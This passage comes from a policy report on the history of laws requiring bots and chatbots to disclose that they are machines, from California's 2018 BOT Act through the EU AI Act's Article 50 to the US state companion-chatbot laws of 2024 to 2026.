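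His distinction works better for crowds of fake supporters than for a single bot. A hundred thousand accounts that appear to be a hundred thousand voters misrepresent public opinion. The deception is much smaller when one bot posts its owner's sincere opinion, which may also be true. A person with a few hundred false names can also fake a crowd without any software, and Hertzberg's reply would not apply to that person.

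The privacy committee's staff thought the May version restricted too much speech, because it covered any bot on any subject, but also missed some deception, because it allowed a bot to lie about anything except being a bot. They hoped that limiting the ban to commercial and electoral deception would make it more like a ban on fraud, which the First Amendment protects less.

The limits created their own legal risk, because courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular subjects. The same staff had given a ban on speech about war as an example of such a law. They still called the narrowed bill content-neutral, although it applied only when a bot was trying to influence a sale or a vote. The arts committee's staff wrote that a court would have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

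After Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill, EFF called the changes "a crucial victory". Other critics included Consumers Union, the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, which praised Hertzberg's foresight but told the legislature on 30 August that it opposed the bill (Consumers Union, 2018). Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it naive to expect legislators to fix in a few paragraphs a problem the industry was struggling with.

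### What the final wording covers

The Assembly passed the final version by 64 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 32 to 7. The law was much narrower than the alarm that had prompted it. Hertzberg gave three examples of the harm bots do in his interview with Eaves, shortly before the bill became law, and the law fits none of them well.

His first example was a company that misleads investors by counting bots among its followers. But a bot that only follows an account sends no message with content that could deceive anyone, and shares in a company are probably not "goods or services". His second example was a business that sells fake followers, but deceiving customers about what they are buying was already fraud.

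The third example was the flood of bots after the Parkland shooting that tried to inflame both sides of the gun debate. Hertzberg also mentioned people, not bots, in Bulgaria who earned thousands of dollars a day from invented headlines. The law would apply only if the operator was trying to influence a vote in an election and knowingly deceived people about the content of the posts.

The law's wording also doesn't easily cover the most common trick of 2016, which was using many scripts to retweet one message. The retweets deceive people about how popular the message is, but the message itself may be an accurate quotation from a candidate.

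In ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for California trial lawyers, Richard Schwartz wrote that nobody yet knew what "substantially all" meant in the law's definition of a bot. A customer-service account might not count as a bot if an employee took over after a few automated questions. Schwartz thought a label in the account's name or profile would probably be enough disclosure. But someone who sees a bot's post in their feed may never open its profile.

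The enacted law banned deceptive bots anywhere "online", which it defined as any public website or application. Schwartz and EFF both wrote that it applied only to platforms with at least 10 million US visitors a month, but the text does not support this. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the law otherwise uses only in a clause saying that it imposes no duty on platforms' service providers. The term is left over from the deleted reporting system and an earlier definition of a bot.

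The law also names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The Assembly's budget committee expected investigations and prosecutions to cost the state's justice department tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer. Officials and people who have lost money can probably sue under California's general law against unfair competition, which covers any unlawful business practice. Voters would find it much harder to show such a loss.

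A deceived customer could already sue for fraud, and Schwartz wondered whether the new law would add anything. The law's clearest addition concerned elections, where protection for speech is strongest.

### The federal bills

Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill of June 2018 avoided the word "bot". It covered software "intended to impersonate or replicate human activity on social media", as Eaves reported. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to write rules requiring platforms to make their users disclose such software, the kind of platform duty that California had just dropped. It would also have restricted candidates' and parties' use of bots. Feinstein reintroduced the bill in 2019, but Congress passed neither version.

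In July 2020 the Commission sent Congress a report on social media bots in advertising. It used its case against Devumi to show what it could already do about bots under the old law against deceptive practices. That law covers commerce, so it offered no remedy for the political bots that had caused most of the alarm.

### Where the five assumptions appear

The final definition rests on the assumption that either a machine or a person runs an account. If a person does a substantial part of the posting, the account is not a bot and its operator need not disclose the automation. Legislators had some warning that this was too simple, since the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted Varol and colleagues on "hybrid" accounts and EFF wrote about human-machine teams. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that the definition depends on an account's outward appearance rather than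 its software. That description fits the March version better than the final one, because the final phrase "the result of a person" refers to how the posts were produced, which a reader can't see.

The evidence behind the law assumed that software could find and count bots. Legislators relied on this assumption whenever they read that Twitter had 48 million bots, and so did Hertzberg when an earlier version of his bill gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether an account was human. The enacted law dropped that clause and depends less on this assumption. It doesn't require anyone to detect bots, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that an account was a bot.

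The ban on misleading people about a bot's "artificial identity" assumes that people are harmed because they don't know they are dealing with a machine. The privacy committee's staff asked Hertzberg to clarify this assumption, but nobody offered evidence for it. The closest thing to evidence in the file is the sponsor's statistic that only 44% of children said they could tell false news from real news, which measures their confidence in judging news, whether a person or a bot posted it.

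Disclosure removes all liability under section 17941, the law's central section. This makes sense if disclosure also removes the harm, and Hertzberg made that argument when he wrote that users who know an account is automated can "judge the content accordingly". The file contains no experiments with bot labels. The staff did recognize the idea's limits, noting that an honest label would not make a fraudulent message legal under other laws.

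The law applies only to people who intend to deceive, so its usefulness depends on whether the authorities can identify and reach them. Hertzberg told Eaves that the law had no force outside California, but he hoped companies would apply its standards elsewhere, as refrigerator makers had done with the state's energy rules. Refrigerator makers sell products in California, however, while a covert operator abroad may have no business there to lose. Twitter and Facebook did have business there, but the final law required nothing of them.

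## How the duty to disclose entered European law, and its other roots

On 25 April 2018, while California's legislators were still rewriting their bot bill, the European Commission wrote in a strategy for AI that people "should know whether they are communicating with a machine or another human". The next day, in *Tackling online disinformation* (2018), it asked social-media companies to mark bots.

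The two ideas sound alike but led to different rules. The request about bots became part of a voluntary code for platforms. The sentence about machines, which appeared under a heading on consumers, is an early version of Article 50 of the AI Act.

### The request to mark bots

The Commission wrote its disinformation paper with elections in mind. It was preparing for the European Parliament elections of May 2019, and it cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. It said bots could "artificially amplify" false stories, and also mentioned fake accounts and "troll factories". It cited no study for this passage.

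The Commission asked platforms for "clear marking systems and rules for bots", so that nobody could confuse a bot's activity with a person's. In an earlier public consultation, which drew 2,986 replies, most respondents thought that telling users when a bot had written or spread something would have a strong effect on disinformation. Nobody had yet tested whether such labels worked.

The same paper warned that cheap software could now make convincing fake pictures and videos, called deepfakes, although most known disinformation consisted of written articles. The Commission asked platforms to mark bots but did not ask them to label deepfakes. Three years later, its draft AI law included a requirement to label deepfakes but did not mention social bots.

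Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations signed the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* in October 2018. The Code did not commit them to marking bots, though people often describe it as a promise to do so. The signatories quoted the Commission's request for marking in the list of purposes and again in an introductory clause, where they recognised its importance. In the numbered commitments, they promised only "clear policies regarding identity and the misuse of automated bots" and a public explanation of which automated systems they did not allow, so a company could meet both commitments without labelling any accounts. They also insisted on their right to let people use accounts anonymously.

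The Sounding Board, a panel of media organisations, academics and campaigners that advised on the Code, complained that the Code contained "no clear and meaningful commitments". The Commission nevertheless treated marking bots as one of the platforms' commitments. Its *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018), published that December, listed "marking systems for automated bots" among the things the Commission would check before the European elections. The Commission also planned to ask each platform what it had done to ensure that all bots were clearly labelled.

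The European Commission monitored Facebook, Google and Twitter from January to May 2019, according to its *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022), and assessed the whole Code in 2020. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission described "significant shortcomings", including uneven application across platforms and countries and the limits of any voluntary scheme. In 2022 Twitter offered an optional label to everyone who ran an automated account.

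In all these papers the stated reason for marking bots is disinformation, especially around elections. The alarm of 2016 to 2019 clearly shaped them, but none of them created a legal duty.

### Germany's labelling rule

Germany made labelling automated posts a legal duty in the Interstate Media Treaty, which took effect in November 2020. The treaty is an agreement among the 16 German states, which regulate the media. Section 18(3) covers posts that a computer program creates automatically on a social network from an account that looks as though it is meant for use by a person. Whoever runs the account must disclose the automation in a readable notice beside or before the post. Section 93(4) requires the social network to ensure that they do.

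The German states' rule is much closer to Hertzberg's original plan than the law California passed. It does not require proof that the operator meant to deceive anyone, and it is not limited to sales and votes. It puts the notice on the post, where readers will see it, and keeps a duty on platforms. It also covers prewritten messages that a program sends out, which is how most bots of 2016 worked.

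Because of this breadth, people who schedule their own posts may also have to label them, a problem the Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned about in California's May draft.

The German rule probably exists because of the alarm. Chancellor Angela Merkel warned parliament about bots and trolls two weeks after Trump's election, and the main parties said they would not use social bots in the 2017 campaign. The Oxford group then found that highly automated accounts had played only a minor part in that campaign, but the states still adopted the rule. Section 18(3) doesn't mention elections, so the evidence for this origin comes from the political debate that preceded it.

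Germany had to notify the Commission of the draft treaty, so officials in Brussels had the German rule more than a year before they published their own draft on AI. They could have copied it, but the notification doesn't prove that they did.

### Human dignity

The idea behind the Commission's sentence about machines appears in a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), a panel that advises the Commission. The panel derived the idea from human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

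The panel took dignity to mean that every human being is worthy of respect, and argued that it depends partly on our relations with one another. People therefore need to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, so the panel concluded that there had to be "(legal) limits" on leading them to believe that a machine is human. It added that people should be able to reserve some tasks for humans.

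The case for a rule against election bots depends on bots misleading voters and on labels helping. The dignity argument holds that people have a right to know what they are talking to, so a company that hides this wrongs them even when the machine's advice is good and nobody changes their mind. Experiments on whether labels reduce persuasion therefore matter far less to the dignity argument.

But the argument also covers fewer cases. It is persuasive for conversations, where a person may confide in the other party or feel obliged to be polite. A script that reposts a hashtag has no obvious relationship with a voter. A law based on the panel's reasoning would naturally cover chatbots but not most of the bots of 2016.

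The European Commission took up the idea in a more commercial form in its AI strategy, under the heading "Empowering individuals and consumers to make the most of AI". The Commission wanted consumers to have clear information, a way to reach a human, and a way to have an automated decision corrected, because it believed people would use AI more if they trusted it. It also announced ethics guidelines that would "build on the work of" the ethics panel.

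### The ethics guidelines and the White Paper

The Commission, which had earlier consulted an expert group on fake news, asked a new group of 52 experts to write the guidelines. In their first draft, in December 2018, the experts listed "covert AI systems" among their critical concerns. They wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine, because otherwise those who control AI could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. They also feared that confusing the two could lead to emotional attachment and reduce the value people place on being human.

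The worry about manipulation, which resembles the worry about election bots, became less prominent in the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The guidelines place the rule under transparency: "AI systems should not represent themselves as humans to users." They add that people have a right to be told they are interacting with an AI system, and that they should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it.

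In the checklist at the end of the guidelines, the experts ask developers of chatbots and other conversational systems whether users know that they are talking to a machine. For systems that simulate social contact, they ask whether the system makes clear that it has no feelings. The experts mention elections in a passage on AI and democracy, but not as the reason for telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

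They did name one of their sources, the ethics panel's principles, and wrote that they were building on the panel's work. The Commission welcomed the guidelines and included the idea in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, which prepared the ground for legislation. There it proposed that companies inform citizens when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is "immediately obvious". It argued that providing information would promote responsible use, build trust and help people seek redress. It noted that data protection law already contained some rules of this kind.

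By then the idea had spread beyond the EU. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that include making people aware of their interactions with AI systems.

### The draft law of 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with its proposal for the AI Act to explain the problem and compare possible solutions, treats deceiving people about whether they are dealing with a machine as a problem of human dignity. It says that dignity requires treating people with respect and not as mere objects, and that misleading someone into thinking an AI system is a person might breach it, "depending on the circumstances".

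The Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to detailed requirements for every AI system. It chose strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and almost none for the rest. It made exceptions for two cases in which "people might be deceived" and existing law offered too little help. Companies would have to label deepfakes, and tell people that they were talking to a chatbot if they might otherwise take it for a person.

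The two duties have different sources. For chatbots, the Commission's footnote cites a draft UN recommendation on the ethics of AI, which would protect people's right to know whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine imitating one. (The footnote names UNICEF but links to UNESCO.) For deepfakes, it cites a request from the European Parliament, measures in Britain and some American states, and a report by Europol and a UN institute about criminal uses of AI.

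One of the American references links to California's Assembly Bill 730 of 2019, which restricted deceptive videos and recordings of candidates shortly before an election. So the Commission did look at how California was protecting elections, but it cited this law for its deepfake rule, and the footnote on chatbots does not mention the BOT Act.

The EU dealt with elections mostly in a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission considered banning AI that exploits voters through targeted messages but decided against it because its proposal for that act already covered the problem. It left electoral campaigns off its list of high-risk uses for similar reasons. The act, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections, including those from automated misuse of their services, but does not require them to label bots.

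The 2016 alarm appears in the background work. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a consultants' report for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) cited the "fake news" controversy of 2016 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal as examples of AI undermining free elections. They presented both as proof of "far-reaching impacts", although the best study of Russian tweets later found no measurable effect on votes. In their summary, they treated this as a danger of manipulated information on social media and did not connect it with a duty to identify chatbots. The report carries a notice that it reflects only their views.

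In April 2021, the European Commission published a draft law, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Article 52 of the draft contained transparency rules for systems "intended to interact with natural persons", for software that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data, and for deepfakes. The draft's introductory paragraphs, or recitals, gave the risk of "impersonation or deception" as the reason for these rules.

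That wording is broad enough to cover a political bot that argues with voters. But the draft placed the duty on the company that develops the system. Also, an account that only reposts other people's messages does not interact with anyone in the ordinary sense. The Commission had asked for bots to be labelled in 2018 and knew that its voluntary scheme was failing. If it had wanted the AI Act to solve that problem, it would probably have written the article differently.

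### The final text

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Article 52 of the draft became Article 50. Recital 132 repeats the phrase about impersonation and deception. The legislators also specified that a company need not tell people they are dealing with a machine if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

That phrase comes from consumer law. Since the 1990s, European courts have used almost the same words to describe the average consumer when deciding whether an advertisement or package is misleading, and the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices repeats them. The match is too close to be an accident, and it suggests that the legislators thought of the person talking to a chatbot as a customer.

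The larger change extended the rules on AI-generated content to text. Those in the 2021 draft covered only fake images, sound and video. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the law, and the final version also requires AI-generated text to be marked. Recital 133 justifies marking on the grounds that machines can now produce large quantities of content that people find hard to tell from human work, which raises the risk of "misinformation and manipulation at scale", fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Recital 134 deals with deepfakes and with AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and Recital 135 encourages codes of practice for labelling.

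The legislators explain in recital 136 that marking AI-generated content will help the largest platforms meet their duties under the Digital Services Act, in particular by reducing harm to elections and public debate from disinformation. They also added AI systems designed to influence how people vote to the high-risk list. The Commission had left these systems out. Legislators were again concerned about elections, as in 2018, but the concern was now about AI-generated content, and the recital does not mention accounts that pose as people.

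### Proposals from elsewhere

Well before 2016, people had suggested that machines should identify themselves. In 2010 two British research councils, which fund engineering and the humanities, brought experts together to write principles of robotics. The experts had in mind robot pets and companions that might lead lonely or confused people to believe a machine cared for them. Their fourth principle was that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The experts did not object to the illusion as long as the user could always "lift the curtain" and see the machine, as in *The Wizard of Oz*.

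In *Turing's Red Flag*, first circulated in 2015, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law requiring an autonomous system to be "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system" and to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Walsh's examples included self-driving cars and programs that play online poker, where human opponents might want to know that they were playing a machine.

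In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and civil law. It attached a model licence under which designers were to ensure that robots are "identifiable as robots when interacting with humans". The Commission's impact assessment lists the resolution among the political steps that led to the AI Act. The resolution is thus a European source for the duty to disclose that predates both papers of April 2018, though it was mainly about physical machines and who pays when they cause damage.

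Two American opinion pieces from 2017 are different because they were written with political bots in mind. In July, the law professor Tim Wu called in the New York Times for a "Blade Runner" law that would require automated programs to state "I am a robot". The name comes from the film about androids who pass as people. Wu complained that bots bought up theatre tickets, but his main argument was that machines posing as people threaten democratic societies.

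In September, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed three rules for AI in the same newspaper. One was that a system "must clearly disclose that it is not human". He cited Jill Watson, a program that had worked as a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech without the students realising it was a machine. He considered the use of pro-Trump bots before the 2016 election, as reported by researchers at Oxford, a more serious example. His argument about AI in general thus drew on the Oxford posting rule.

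Etzioni's article is the clearest evidence that the bot alarm affected thinking about chatbots, at least in the United States. It is unclear whether the alarm reached the people who wrote the European texts. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission named several outside efforts that would inspire its guidelines, including the Asilomar principles, a list that AI researchers drew up in 2017. It did not name Wu, Etzioni or Walsh, and the Asilomar list contains no rule that machines must identify themselves. But the Commission offered these efforts only as examples, so leaving the three writers out is weak evidence that they had no influence.

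The best-known incident came on 8 May 2018, a few days after the two Commission papers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make bookings. Duplex paused and said "um" while booking a haircut, and the woman at the salon gave no sign of noticing she was talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google said that Duplex would identify itself.

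Duplex came too late to have inspired the ethics panel, the AI strategy or California's original bill. It could have influenced the 52 experts, who started work that summer and discussed machine identity at some length in their first draft. The episode also showed that a respectable company might pass a machine off as a person without any political motive, a possibility the bot debate had mostly ignored.

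Rules on recorded sales calls are older still. Since 1991 US law has restricted calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, and callers must state who they are at the start of the message. California requires a live person to introduce the recording and get the listener's consent before playing it. A 2002 EU directive allows automated marketing calls only to people who agreed in advance.

These laws on recorded calls are a precedent for telling people at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with a machine. But legislators passed them to stop unwanted calls. Deception was less of a concern, because a recording that could not answer questions would not have fooled anyone for long. The laws are better evidence that a disclosure duty can work against identifiable businesses than of where the AI Act came from.

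### Influence and resemblance

A citation shows that the later text's drafters knew the earlier one and wanted to be seen to follow it. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because two groups can arrive at the same phrase or take it from a third, though this is less likely with long, unusual phrases. Timing alone can only rule out influence, as it does for Duplex and the April 2018 strategy.

| Earlier text or event | Later text | Evidence of a link |
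|---|---|---|
| Ethics panel's statement, March 2018 | Commission's AI strategy and the experts' guidelines | Both cite it |
| Experts' guidelines, 2019 | White Paper and draft AI Act | The Commission describes each as building on the last |
| Parliament's robot resolution, 2017 | Draft AI Act | The Commission cites it as background, but not for the chatbot duty |
| Commission's request to mark bots, April 2018 | Code of Practice | The signatories quote it |
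| California's deepfake law, 2019 | Deepfake label in the draft AI Act | The Commission links to it |
| The average-consumer test | Exception in Article 50 | Nearly identical wording |
| Duplex, May 2018 | Experts' guidelines | Timing only |
| Robotics principles and Walsh's red flag | Experts' guidelines | Similar idea, no known citation |
| German rule, 2020 | Draft AI Act | The Commission knew of it, but no borrowing is known |
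| BOT Act, 2018 | Article 50 | Similar idea, no known citation |

The chatbot duty therefore has a documented history in concerns about human dignity and consumer trust. Each text cites the previous one as a whole, and none traces the sentence about machines from paper to paper. But the sentence appears at every stage, and wherever the Commission gave a reason, it was something other than election bots.

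The alarm over bots led to the Code of Practice, very probably to the German rule, and, through recital 136, to part of the case for marking AI-generated content. It may also have made the chatbot duty easier to pass, though this influence can't be measured from citations. The Commission was working on bots and on AI in the same week of 2018, and by the time the AI Act reached the Parliament, few politicians would have wanted to defend letting machines pass as human. But the idea was already in the robotics principles of 2010 and the Parliament's resolution of 2017, so the EU would probably have required chatbots to identify themselves even without the alarm over bots.

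## The disclosure rules of 2024 to 2026 compared with the 2018 law

The BOT Act, which is still in force, bans one kind of deception by whoever runs an automated account. The rules that legislators passed between 2024 and 2026 mostly apply instead to companies that offer chatbots or tools for generating text and pictures. These companies must disclose that a chatbot is a machine or mark what their tools produce, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

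### The rules side by side

Three parts of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act matter for bots. Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact with people, Article 50(2) requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and Article 50(4) requires labels on deepfakes and on some published text. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and offers it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work.

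| Rule | What it covers | Must there be intent to deceive? | Subjects | Who has the duty | If the machine is obvious | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT Act (California, July 2019) | Accounts that post wholly or almost wholly by software | Yes | Sales and elections | Whoever uses the bot | No separate exemption | Prosecutors, under general consumer law; $2,500 per violation |
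| Article 50(1) (EU, August 2026) | AI systems that interact directly with people | No | Any | Provider | Exempt if almost no doubt remains | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Article 50(2) (EU, August 2026) | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | No | Any | Provider | No exemption, though minor editing is exempt | As for Article 50(1) |
| Article 50(4) (EU, August 2026) | Deepfakes, and AI text that no person has reviewed | No | Any for deepfakes; matters of public interest for text | Deployer | Fantastical images are exempt | As for Article 50(1) |
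| Utah (May 2024, narrowed in 2025) | Generative AI that deals with consumers | No | Consumer business and licensed professions | The business or professional | Notice mostly due only on request | State consumer agency; $2,500 per violation |
| SB 243 (California, January 2026) | Companion chatbots | No | Any conversation with a companion | Operator of the service | Exempt, except for known minors | Injured users; $1,000 per violation, or their actual loss if greater |
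| HB 2225 (Washington, January 2027) | Companion chatbots | No | Any conversation with a companion | Operator of the service | Notice due anyway | The state and users, under consumer law |

Only the BOT Act depends on what the operator intended. Under Article 50(1) a company that simply forgot the notice has broken the rule.

The two laws also treat mixed accounts differently. The BOT Act covers an account as a whole, and its application depends on whether a person did a substantial part of the posting. Article 50(1) applies to each reply, so an operator can't avoid the European rule by writing one post in five by hand. A service that blends human and machine replies must identify the machine's, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. It isn't enough that an employee could have stepped in.

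### What Article 50 requires

These details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the article began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

In most cases one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark, a vague name such as "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI is not sufficient. The Commission expects reminders where the risk is greater, as with health advice, children or companion chatbots. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

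The exemption for obvious machines is narrow. The Commission wants providers to use it only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with a machine. People's general awareness that chatbots exist does not count, and a provider can't use the exemption if children, elderly people or others who may be easier to mislead can reach the system. A coding assistant for professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game both qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. On this reading, almost every chatbot open to the public needs a notice, even if it is well known.

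Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can read, for example with a watermark or with data attached to the file, and to make a way of detecting the mark available. The marks should survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as current technology allows. The requirement covers summaries and substantial rewriting but not spelling corrections or translations. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

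Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics and public health. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include checking the facts, and the name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation should be easy to find. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label anything, even a deepfake they share on social media.

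Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, but the Commission "strongly encourages" them to keep the marks and labels that others have added. Article 50 has no equivalent to the duty to investigate suspected bots that was removed from Senator Hertzberg's California bill in 2018.

### The American rules

New Jersey copied the core of the BOT Act in 2020, including its restriction to sales and elections, but later state laws moved away from that model. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was narrowed the next year. It requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks, which doesn't help people who never suspect they are dealing with a machine. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those in which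 the system collects health data and gives medical advice.

Maine's 2025 law requires a business to give notice when its chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer. *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the laws of California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as broader than Washington's, which covers only companion chatbots.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, send a reminder at least every three hours. The operator must also have a plan for handling talk of suicide, and from July 2027 it must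 report each year how often it has referred users to crisis services.

SB 243 responds to concern about people who become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is one. That concern has little in common with the 2016 fear that voters were mistaking bots for other voters. The law's scope is also uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may not know whether the law covers their general-purpose products, and *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that people often use ChatGPT as a companion.

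Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In Washington, the operator must give notice at the start of every chat and at least every three hours after that, and must stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2225*. Both the state and private individuals can sue. Business groups wanted only the state to enforce the law, arguing that private suits would make the standards unpredictable for companies trying to comply. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill unchanged, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). A separate Washington law on labelling AI-generated content takes effect in February 2027.

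Colorado, by contrast, postponed its AI Act of 2024, which included a general duty to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as covering automated tools that influence important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. According to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, the new law omits the separate chatbot notice. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

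The federal government has put more effort into limiting these state laws than into writing a disclosure duty of its own. A Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even Colorado's reduced version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can cancel a state law unless a court agrees that it conflicts with federal law, but they may still discourage states from passing new laws.

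One federal rule does cover AI-generated voices in phone calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that they count as artificial voices under the 1991 law on recorded calls. A few weeks earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

### The bill that would have rewritten the BOT Act

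California came close to updating the BOT Act. Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced Assembly Bill 410 in February 2025 to extend the 2018 law to every subject and remove the need to prove intent. The bill would have required bots to identify themselves when they first contacted someone, answer truthfully if asked what they were, and never try to mislead anyone about it.

California's AB 410 has the clearest documented link to the bot alarm of any recent proposal. The staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410* (2025), begins with the 2018 BOT Act. It says the main concern then was that bots could deceptively influence "commercial or political activity", and argues that generative AI has since made the problem much broader. The bill's sponsor, a youth organisation, called the act's focus on intent "outdated".

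Staff also cited updated versions of the old statistics, including a claim that bots made up half of all web traffic. They wrote, based on a university news article, that between 25% and 68% of Twitter accounts had been bots in 2022. In the same paragraph they cited Meta's estimate that about 3% of its accounts were fake, but did not ask why Twitter's share should be at least eight times as high. They also wrote that Meta had acted against 1.4 billion accounts it had determined to be bots, but their source was Meta's report on fake accounts. Legislative staff had also presented Facebook's fake-account figures as bot figures in 2018.

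Staff misdescribed the law they were amending. Their summary of existing law defines a bot as an account "designed to mimic or behave like the account of a person", but that definition is not in the enacted text. It resembles the drafts that Hertzberg abandoned in the summer of 2018.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation repeated its free-speech argument and said that a duty covering harmless bots serves no important interest. This time, staff answered that a traditional script can only deliver what its programmer wrote, so its posts are the programmer's speech. With a language model, the programmer doesn't choose the words, so the link to any human speaker is weaker. Staff cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 Supreme Court case that constitutional protection might weaken as machines make more of the choices.

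They admitted that the line would be hard to draw when someone carefully shapes a model to express their own views. Their argument also implies that the simple political bots of 2016, which repeated messages people had written, have a stronger claim to protection than a customer-service chatbot.

Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, opposed the bill for a different reason. It thought the 2018 legislators had been right to target deception for money or votes, and cited a member's bot that simply announced on Twitter when local councils were about to discuss surveillance equipment. It also objected to the bill's definition of a bot, which separated posts "not the result of a human being" from posts by generative AI and so seemed to treat AI as a kind of person.

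Wilson then rewrote the definition and made the bot's user, rather than the bot, responsible. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the final version defined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose posts are substantially all "the outputs of GenAI". This would have extended the law to chatbots everywhere but excluded the accounts that had prompted it. For example, a script that only retweets a candidate would no longer have counted as a bot, because it generates nothing.

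The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0 in July. Microsoft also supported it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations then warned in *AB 410* (2025) of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts from new lawsuits. On 29 August the committee held the bill, meaning it did not send it to the full Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) listed no later action as of June 2026.

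Court costs alone probably don't explain why the committee stopped AB 410. Six weeks later, the governor signed SB 243, which also creates lawsuits and lets private people bring them, whereas AB 410 relied on public prosecutors.

### Four cases

An account run by a 2016 script that retweets one candidate is a bot under the BOT Act, but the law probably doesn't cover accurate retweets. Article 50 does not cover the script because the Commission excludes simple rule-based programs from its definition of an AI system. Reposting is also not an exchange, and the script creates no new content to mark. SB 243 does not apply because the script is not a companion chatbot.

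Of the rules described in this report, Germany's 2020 labelling rule fits the script best. The EU's newest disclosure law leaves out scripts like this one, the kind of bot that caused the alarm. If the owner replaced the script with a language model that argued with voters, Article 50(1) of that law would apply, since the Commission lists AI bots on social networks among its examples of what the article covers.

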